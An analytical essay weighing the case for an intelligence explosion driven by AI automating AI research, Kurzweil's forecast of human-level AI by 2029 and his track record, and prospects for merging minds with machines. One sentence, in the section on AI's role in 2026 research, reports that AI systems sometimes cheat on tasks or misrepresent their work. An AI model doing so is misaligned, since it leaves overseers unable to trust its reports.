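In the top row, all possible doublings fit into 60 months, because 12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60. In the bottom row, growth does not run away, and the millionfold gain takes 343 years. Yet the rows look fairly similar at first, since the second doubling takes 9.6 months in the top row and 15 months in the bottom row.

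Economists have a way of estimating b for AI research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2 to the power λ. But doubling A also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the speed by 2 to the power β. So b is 1 + λ − β, and progress runs away if λ is greater than β.

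Li and colleagues quote central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper. On these figures, doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but new ideas also become harder to find, which halves that speed. Progress is therefore about 1.3 times as fast overall, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If doublings kept shortening this way from Chan and colleagues' starting point of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

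This assumes that AI has already taken over all AI research and that no other bottleneck appears. The estimates are also very uncertain. The outcome depends on the ratio of λ to β, and one estimate of λ that Li and colleagues quote has a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. With β at 1.01, the low end would make each doubling take about 21% longer than the last, so growth would slow down. At the high end, all the doublings together would take about eight months. A λ of 1.40 is also odd. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the work they get done, whereas economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work.

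### Each round takes time

The smooth curve conceals a difficulty. If the doublings in the top row of the table could go on, the 20th would take about five days and the 50th about nine minutes. But improvements to AI come in rounds, in which a system designs a successor, someone trains it, and the successor starts work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity only if two conditions both hold:

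- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The improvements, however small, add up to an unlimited total.

The first condition, which concerns the length of the rounds, matters most. If every round lasts three months and squares the system's capability, capability rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after a year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. If each round instead adds only 1, but the first lasts three months and every later one half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months and capability goes to infinity.

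Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Developing a new way to print chips can take decades, and a better training method takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects such changes to eventually stop helping if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues report that a frontier training run can take three months or more. In the example of shrinking doublings, suppose that each doubling is one round and that no round can last less than three months. The doubling time reaches that minimum after about four years. Capability then doubles every three months, so growth is exponential again, at four times the starting rate.

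Ord expects something like this if an explosion happens at all. Growth would accelerate while machines replaced people and rounds got shorter, settle at a faster exponential rate, and then level off near some ceiling. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which a fixed delay before each improvement is used keeps growth from ever reaching infinity. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months.

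Ord notes that in 2003 Kurzweil preferred an equation in which A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, because it gives double exponential growth without reaching infinity at a finite date. Such growth would be a rare exception in the usual model, where any b above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that double exponential growth becomes the normal form of very fast growth once rounds of improvement take time.

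Ord's theorem is strong evidence against an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but almost none against one in the loose sense. Self-improving AI could still advance quickly and be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### How early could anyone tell?

Measuring growth for a while cannot show whether capability will reach infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of growth. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. The growth rate is rising, but if it keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability never reaches infinity.

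Li and colleagues ask an easier question, how soon an observer could tell an accelerating process from a steady exponential one. They make the task as easy as they can. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how much faster improvements would come if there were a runaway. The observer decides once, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real runaway. Using the central estimates above and a starting rate equivalent to one doubling in 4.5 months, they find:

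| Size of each improvement | Improvements the observer must see | Average time until the decision | Time left before infinity (middle 90% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | About 2 to 19 days |

Acceleration is easy to see early when progress comes in many small improvements. When it comes in a few large jumps, the gaps between them vary so much by chance that the acceleration is hard to see until it is nearly over. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because it is unclear what counts as one improvement.

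Waiting for proof could therefore leave too little time to prepare. If each improvement is a doubling, the runaway in this model finishes within a year in 14% of cases. In those cases, a government that needed twelve months to prepare would be too late even if it began on the first day.

Li and colleagues describe these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Real observers would see less than the observer in the model, since companies keep much of their research private and results can take a long time to verify. But they could also see things the model leaves out, such as how much of the work AI is doing. The last column gives the time left until an infinity that Ord's argument suggests will not arrive, so it is better read as the time left before the model breaks down.

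### Computing, experiments and stubborn tasks

A large AI workforce would still need computers for its experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. But if the workforce grows a thousandfold and the number of computers stays the same, each researcher has at most a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, and running the AI researchers uses up some of that.

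In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate whether these companies could replace computing with research labour. The answer depended on their assumptions. In their basic model, the two were good substitutes, so adding many AI researchers could make up for scarce computing. Another model assumed that useful experiments had to grow along with the largest AI models. In that model, labour and computing were complements, so extra researchers achieved little without extra computing. Data on four companies over a decade are too limited to show which model is right.

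It would help to know how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They can already predict some properties of a large model from much smaller ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. But some methods may work well in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers may still have to pay for large experiments.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines a broader version of the problem. It shows that automation can in principle produce explosive growth, but that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The same applies to research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, research would be a hundred times as fast, so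 the speedup depends heavily on the last few tasks.

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked whether the whole economy was approaching a singularity. In his model, cheaper computing makes growth accelerate if information technology can easily replace other inputs. Otherwise, scarce inputs take a rising share of spending and hold growth back. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he ran several tests on economic data and concluded that the singularity was not near. His finding is only weak evidence about an explosion in AI itself, because his data predate today's language models and AI research could speed up well before the rest of the economy did.

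Some of the bottlenecks may also become less limiting. Chan and colleagues cite work in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an intelligence explosion even if some tasks resist automation, though they add that nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. Long training runs might slow progress less if developers could keep improving a model they had already trained, but how far they could improve it is unknown.

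### What AI did in AI research in 2026

Leading AI companies now use AI in most stages of their research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI carried out with only broad human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

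Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26%, and no outsider has repeated them. The figure also measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is not very surprising. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is crude, because AI also helps with work that people lead and may take on extra work of little value, but it shows that AI's share of the work can rise much more than the pace of progress does.

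OpenAI's figures have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This measures how long the agents ran, not how much they produced. OpenAI also noted that growth in computing makes the effect hard to isolate and that people still have to steer the work.

Tests of complete projects provide better evidence, but it is limited. One automated system produced ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards are usually lower than at the conference itself. Results on narrower tasks are mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI has beaten human experts at one research problem in AI safety, and that in some situations it is better than they are at predicting which research ideas will work. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's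 research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so a high score doesn't always mean the research is good.

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a test of whether progress would accelerate on its own. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Their test adds this effect to the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms 1% more efficient would by themselves make improvements arrive 0.3% faster, and the more capable AI they produce would add another 0.5%. Because the total of 0.8% is below 1%, progress would slow unless people added more researchers or computers. If AI's contribution rose to 0.8%, the total would be 1.1% and progress would accelerate without those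 additions.

They then estimate how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase needed.

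This is probably the most useful estimate available, but it is rough. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The threshold depends on the model, and the index may not measure the abilities that matter for research. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They add that AI could become much better at optimising AI without becoming much better at anything else.

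Chan and colleagues are more alarmed by the same evidence. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it and that the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years should be taken seriously. Their paper reviews existing evidence and adds no experiment that would settle the question. Three of them are affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic, which are trying to automate this research, so they know the work unusually well and may have an interest in presenting it as important.

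Sceptics answer that no AI system has yet shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. El Louadi (2025) made this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adding that humans had conceived every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. He also argued that returns were falling, because yearly gains on the MMLU test shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. This comparison is misleading, since scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as they approach it. His main claim has held up better. AI does far more of the research than it did in 2025, but people still set its direction.

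The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raises a deeper objection in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). He accepts that some systems improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. He compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists can make many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another. He also asks what score a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

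An explosion may not need discoveries of that kind at first. The 700-fold gain in training efficiency came largely from many improvements that researchers could test against a score, and AI is getting good at such work. But if neural networks have a limit that only a new idea can raise, Klainerman's question becomes important. If only people continue to have such ideas, AI research would speed up after each one and then stall until someone had the next.

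## Human-level AI by 2029 and Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029. Few forecasters have kept to one date for so long, and 2029 is now close enough to compare his prediction with existing systems. The prediction is hard to judge, however, because he has described it in several ways, some of which would require a far more capable machine than others.

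### What he said would happen

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected computers to routinely pass apparently valid versions of the Turing test by 2029. In this test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Kurzweil expected people to still be arguing about whether machines equalled human intelligence in all its variety. He also expected almost nobody to work in manufacturing, farming or transport by 2029.

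His 2005 book kept the test and the date. It added that a pass would show intelligence indistinguishable from that of a biological human.

The 2024 book kept 2029 as the date for human-level intelligence, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. In an interview with *The Guardian* that June, Kurzweil distinguished human-level intelligence from AGI. He defined the first as matching the most skilled people in a particular field, and expected AI to do so in most respects by 2029, with a few more years for things like writing Oscar-winning screenplays. He defined AGI as AI that can do everything any human can do, but better, and expected that in 2029 too.

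Kurzweil has not changed his 2029 prediction since. *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he told the HumanX conference in San Francisco that AGI would certainly come by 2029 at the latest, though he granted that its definition may be vague. He is writing a book about AGI's arrival and plans to publish it in 2029. On 24 September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still expected AGI around 2029.

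### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *Bet 1*, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that human intelligence grows out of having a body, emotions and a life in the world, and that a machine could not pick all this up from text. Kurzweil thought that engineers would learn how the brain works and build programs that think in the same way.

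Turing left most of the details open, so the two men had to agree on them. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the procedure:

1. A committee of three (Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral member, or people standing in for them) chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know.
2. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three people, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews. All four contestants may invent a life story.
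3. Each judge then labels every contestant human or machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. Each judge also ranks the four contestants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

The computer has to meet both conditions. If the judges rank it 2, 3 and 3, its median rank is 3. If the three people have medians of 4, 2 and 1, the computer has done better than two of them and meets the ranking condition.

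This is a hard test, and luck plays some part in it. If the judges could not tell the computer from a person and ranked everyone at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition only somewhat more than half the time. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide before the test. With an even chance in each of three trials, the computer would pass at least one 87.5% of the time and all three only 12.5% of the time.

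It might also have to settle who counts as human. The judges and contestants must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and the rules give using an external computer as an example of enhancement. Taken literally, that excludes almost everyone who could take part, but the rules allow changes if some part proves unfair or unworkable.

Kurzweil has not been quick to claim that his prediction has come true. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

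The bet was still open in October 2025, and no test under its full rules appears to have taken place since. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus. By October 2025, 525 people had answered, and they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### How chatbots do in Turing tests

The best-known evidence in Kurzweil's favour is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Judges who could not tell would choose the machine half the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of its games and ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, in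 23%.

Much of GPT-4.5's success came from the researchers' instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that role, its rate fell to 36%, a clear failure. The finding therefore applies to the model combined with a role that people wrote for it.

Five minutes split between two conversations is also much shorter than two hours with each contestant. In two hours a judge can teach the contestant a new game and see how it plays, or return to a story from the first ten minutes and look for contradictions. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria found in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) that an off-the-shelf language model could pass a simple version of the test but failed a tougher one with more time and better-equipped judges.

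Models have improved a great deal since then, but greater ability doesn't make a machine better at passing as human. A contestant that instantly multiplies two eight-digit numbers reveals that it is a machine, so a very capable one would have to hide much of what it can do. Developers also have little commercial reason to build a machine that passes as human, and they usually train chatbots to say that they are AI. Someone who set out to win the bet with a current model would have a good chance. But winning would show only that the machine can imitate a person in conversation, and Kurzweil's later definitions require much more.

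### Beyond conversation

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions, tests whether a system can learn something new. The player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%.

In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that treats every developer's model alike, so it is the one to use when comparing models. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as the record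 of the game grows.

Which score is relevant to Kurzweil's prediction depends on whether the AI includes its supporting software. He predicted what machines would be able to do, and a machine may reasonably include that software, which favours the higher score. But a person learns a new game without an engineer to organise their memory, which favours the lower one. With either score, a test that every system had failed in March was nearly useless as an argument against him six months later. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and a system could master these games and still be unable to run a business or repair a boiler.

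METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to work. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results to show how a system's chance of success falls the longer a task takes people. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and a little over three and a half hours for its GPT-5 (2025). In 2026 it reached about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

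For a more recent Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR would say only "at least 16 hours" because it has too few tasks longer than that. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which cannot measure how far the best systems exceed that length.

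A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Even 80% is low for a job with many stages. If a job consists of ten tasks that must all succeed, a worker who completes each task 80% of the time finishes the job about 11% of the time. At 99% per task, that rises to about 90%. A system can do better than this, but only if it notices its mistakes and tries again. This unreliability is a reason to doubt that AI has reached human level now. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will do so by 2029, because horizons at 80% have also been lengthening quickly.

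Automation of physical work is further behind. Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that reliable household robots would be everywhere by 2019, but people still do their own housework. Driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but farming alone employs roughly a quarter of the world's workers. Even if engineers built a robot tomorrow that could do all of this work, three years would hardly be enough time to manufacture as many as needed. So the part of the 1999 forecast about jobs in farming, factories and transport will almost certainly fail. That doesn't count against his narrower claims, because an AI could surpass every mathematician and still be unable to do farm work.

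### Was he 86% right?

Kurzweil's supporters often answer doubts about his 2029 prediction by pointing to his forecasting record. In March 2026, РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* was still repeating his claim that 86% of his predictions come true.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions that his own 1999 book had made for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in total, with 17 partly correct and three wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another count he had made for the same book, in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total.

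In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group, recruited through a website where people earned points for good deeds, rated them more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results. The harshest scoring, from 2022, accepted four of the 59 predictions that could be graded from a Wikipedia list.

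| Scorer | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Website volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Strict scoring, 2022 | Various dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Even the 24% may overstate his accuracy, because it pools all the individual votes. Only three of the 105 statements about 2019 had an average rating that rounds to "true", while 32 had one that rounds to "false".

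Much of the disagreement comes from the rules of scoring. One prediction for 2009 was that computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings and pins and credit cards up to a thin book. In 2009 people could buy computers the size of a book, and music players with good screens that were not much bigger than a credit card. Nobody wore a ring with a high-resolution display. The same facts then give several verdicts:

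| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every part must be true by the date | False |
| Each size counts as a separate prediction | About two right out of four |
| The general direction counts | True, since computers did get smaller and more varied |
| Anything likely within a couple of years counts | "Essentially correct", in Kurzweil's view |

The strict rule is harsh on forecasters who add detail, because one wrong item makes the whole prediction count as wrong. But the most generous rule has failed here by its own standard, because the smart rings people now buy to track their sleep still have no such screen.

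Kurzweil also stretched the meaning of words. He had predicted computers "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and one of his examples of success was a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In counting these, he included the printer on the desk and suggested that a chip with several processing cores might count as several computers.

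Kurzweil has a better case when he argues that a prediction was merely late. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, which a critic called laughably wrong. At the end of 2010 the fastest machine was still almost eight times too slow, but IBM was already building one that would reach the target in 2012. If speed doubles every year, a forecast that is eight times too high is only three years early, so both men had a point. The eightfold error would have mattered to anyone who bought equipment based on the forecast, but less to someone wondering whether such machines would ever exist.

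The scores also don't account for how hard each prediction was. Among the predictions for 2019, Armstrong's volunteers gave the best rating to the statement that a human underclass would still be a problem, and the next best to one about continuing worries over privacy. The privacy prediction was fairly impressive for 1999, but neither prediction depends on the law of accelerating returns. The volunteers unanimously judged several bold predictions false, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing virtual sense of touch. Nobody has scored what other forecasters would have said about the same questions in 1999, so it is hard to tell whether 30 or 40% is good. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, which seems about right for the 2009 predictions and slightly generous for the 2019 ones.

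### From computing to medicine and minds

Kurzweil has done best on the price and speed of computing, which he could plot on a graph. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil's software forecasts had aged well too, and that he had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change. Speech recognition and live translation arrived several years late but now work. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotube chips to dominate by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon.

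His forecasts about ageing have been his least accurate. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. In 2016 he put the date at about 2029, and in a lecture at MIT in October 2025 he put it at about 2032. 이 reports that he repeated the 2032 date in April 2026 and added that people already get back four months for each year they live. In the United States, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old rose from 19.1 years in 2010 to 19.7 in 2024, a gain of about two weeks a year. These are population averages, and people who take unusual care of themselves may do better, but nothing in the figures suggests that the gain will soon grow 25-fold, as his forecast requires.

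Success with computers doesn't carry over to medicine, because finding out whether a drug adds ten years to life may take decades. Cheaper computing helps researchers find candidate drugs but does much less to shorten that time.

Human-level AI is closer to computing than to medicine, because developers can test software quickly. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for 27 years, though he has moved his date for ageing later. According to РИА Новости, he recalls that when he first gave the 2029 date, experts at a Stanford conference expected human-level AI to take about a century. He deserves credit for a forecast that now looks much closer to the truth than theirs.

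However, Kurzweil was partly right for the wrong reason, because the brain research he was counting on contributed little. A roughly correct date is weaker evidence that a forecaster's method works when the progress came about in a different way than he predicted.

Some readers of the scorings suspect that Kurzweil predicts the right developments but gets the timing wrong. If he is usually ten years early, human-level AI would come in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the 30 years from 1999 to 2029 become 60, and the date is 2059. Neither correction deserves much confidence, because the scored predictions were mostly about gadgets, schools and virtual reality. With three years to go, tests of actual AI systems are better evidence about 2029 than his record on those subjects.

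### Scoring the prediction at the end of 2029

The argument over rings and pins will probably return in 2029 on a larger scale. It would help to fix the standards now, while nobody knows the result. These are reasonable ones for the three main versions of the claim:

| What AI must do | True | Nearly true | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a demanding Turing test (1999, 2005 and the bet) | A computer passes under the bet's rules, or equally hard ones, by 31 December 2029 | It convinces most judges but fails the ranking, or passes within a few years | Careful judges can still pick out the best machines after two hours |
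| Match the most skilled people in most fields (2024) | AI does the work of leading professionals in most fields, as reliably as they do and without their help | It does so only where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming | Experts still have to correct most of its longer pieces of work |
| Do everything any human can do, but better (2024) | People are no longer better at any kind of work, including physical work | A few skills remain | Whole occupations, such as nursing and plumbing, still need human ability |

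On present evidence, passing the Turing test is the version of the prediction most likely to come true, if somebody organises a proper test. Matching the most skilled people in most fields is possible but uncertain. It depends mainly on whether AI keeps getting more reliable on long tasks, and on whether skills learned where a computer can check the answer carry over to fields where it can't. AI probably won't do everything better than any human by 2029, because robots would have to improve far more in three years than they have in the past twenty.

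Kurzweil made a film in which an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money if that happened, but argues that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", since his critics expected such a machine to take centuries or never arrive. That is a fair reply to those critics, but he has always presented 2029 as a specific date, and anyone who planned a career, a pension or a law around it would be wrong by four years.

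## Merging with machines or being replaced by them

If AI surpasses people, they might merge with it, as Kurzweil predicts, or it might form a separate kingdom of life without them, as Lovelock predicts. Lovelock told Powell that he took the idea of a separate kingdom from Margulis's work on endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another. More than 1.5 billion years ago, a single cell took in a bacterium without digesting it. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply energy in the cells of animals and plants. Later, one line of these cells also took in a photosynthesising bacterium, and plants descend from that line.

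Five years earlier, Lovelock had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same biology. According to The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock* (2014), his previous book suggested that machines would meld with organic life through endosymbiosis. The resulting ecosystem would have silicon leaves that turned sunlight into electricity for herbivores to feed on. He also thought then that a hotter world would suit electronic life, but he later argued that machines would need a cool one.

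Mitochondria are an imperfect precedent for Kurzweil too. Over time they lost most of their genes or passed them to the host cell. Human mitochondria keep only 37 and cannot live on their own. The merger worked, but the mitochondria became a component of the cell, and a human who merged with a much faster machine might likewise become a component of the machine.

Speed is a better reason to doubt that a merger would last. A merged mind that waited for its biological part at every step would think at biological speed, so its rivals would gain by leaving that part out. Something like this happened in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that was open to grandmasters with computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing at normal playing speeds. A merger would last only if the human part contributed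 something or was worth keeping for its own sake.

### Brain implants in 2026

The technology closest to a merger is the brain-computer interface, a device that records the activity of brain cells and turns it into commands. The best-known developer is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk expects humans and machines to merge.

Neuralink's implant records activity in the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. Software learns which patterns go with which attempted movements, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's published results. By late January 2026 the company had 21 participants, with trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Several controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, as fast as an able-bodied person with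 a mouse. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

Neuralink's brain implants offer a real benefit, although the figures come from the company itself. One participant fed himself with a robotic arm. The first participant had trouble when the implant's threads pulled back from his brain, but after Neuralink made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 people.

The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes a more recent experiment in which Neuralink took a model trained for one participant, kept 99% of its settings fixed and used it for another. It performed better than the second participant's existing model. If this holds more widely, engineers would not have to train a new model from scratch for each person.

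In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial of its brain-computer implant, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). By then, more than 30 people had received the implant. A pivotal trial is the large test that usually comes before an application to sell a device. This one will enrol people with severe paralysis from the nerve disease ALS and follow them for 24 months, so full results will not arrive before late 2028.

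None of this has yet made anyone more intelligent. The implant has about 1,000 electrodes, and the human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, or about 16 million for each electrode. Ordinary speech carries about 39 bits a second, four times as much as the cursor, so a healthy person who had the brain surgery would communicate with a computer more slowly through the implant than by talking to it.

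Merging with machines would also require sending signals into the brain. Cochlear implants already do this, and more than a million people have received one, but they restore a sense. Nobody has shown how a device could put a thought, a skill or a memory into a human brain.

### Robots in the capillaries

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI without surgery. In a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he predicted that in the 2030s "robots the size of molecules" would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud. Miles reports an earlier version in which the robots are made of DNA strands. In an interview excerpted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil told the author Martin Ford that the robots would link the top layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to an artificial neocortex in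 the cloud.

The route makes some sense. Almost every neuron lies within about 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of a capillary, so a robot in the bloodstream could get close to any of them without cutting tissue. But each robot would have to:

- fit through a tube 5 to 10 micrometres wide without blocking it
- stay in place against the flow of blood
- detect or trigger the activity of particular neurons through the capillary wall
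- obtain power and exchange data with the outside, along with millions of other robots

Researchers have managed parts of this separately. In 2025 a group at MIT led by Deblina Sarkar attached electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed spot in the brain. There, the devices stimulated nearby neurons, using power from near-infrared light shone from outside the head. But the inflammation determined where the devices went, and they recorded nothing. The same year, engineers in Pennsylvania and Michigan presented swimming robots with onboard computers. The robots measured about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, so even their thinnest side was at least five times the width of a capillary.

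The 2030s therefore look much too early for putting robots in people's brains. In 1998, a paralysed man moved a cursor using an electrode implanted in his cortex, but a pivotal trial of such an implant came only 28 years later. Regulators would want to know how millions of robots affect a healthy brain over several years, even if AI speeds up the design work, as Kurzweil would plausibly argue.

### Living long enough to merge

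Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he also needs medicine to keep people alive until the merger. He relies on longevity escape velocity, the point at which each year of research adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy.

Suppose someone has 24 years left to live. Older Americans have recently gained about two weeks of life expectancy a year, and at that rate the 24 years would become about 25. If medicine added four months a year, as Kurzweil says it already does, they would become 36. At six months a year they would become 48, and at twelve they would never run out. The total rises more steeply as the rate approaches a full year, so an error in the rate can change the result greatly.

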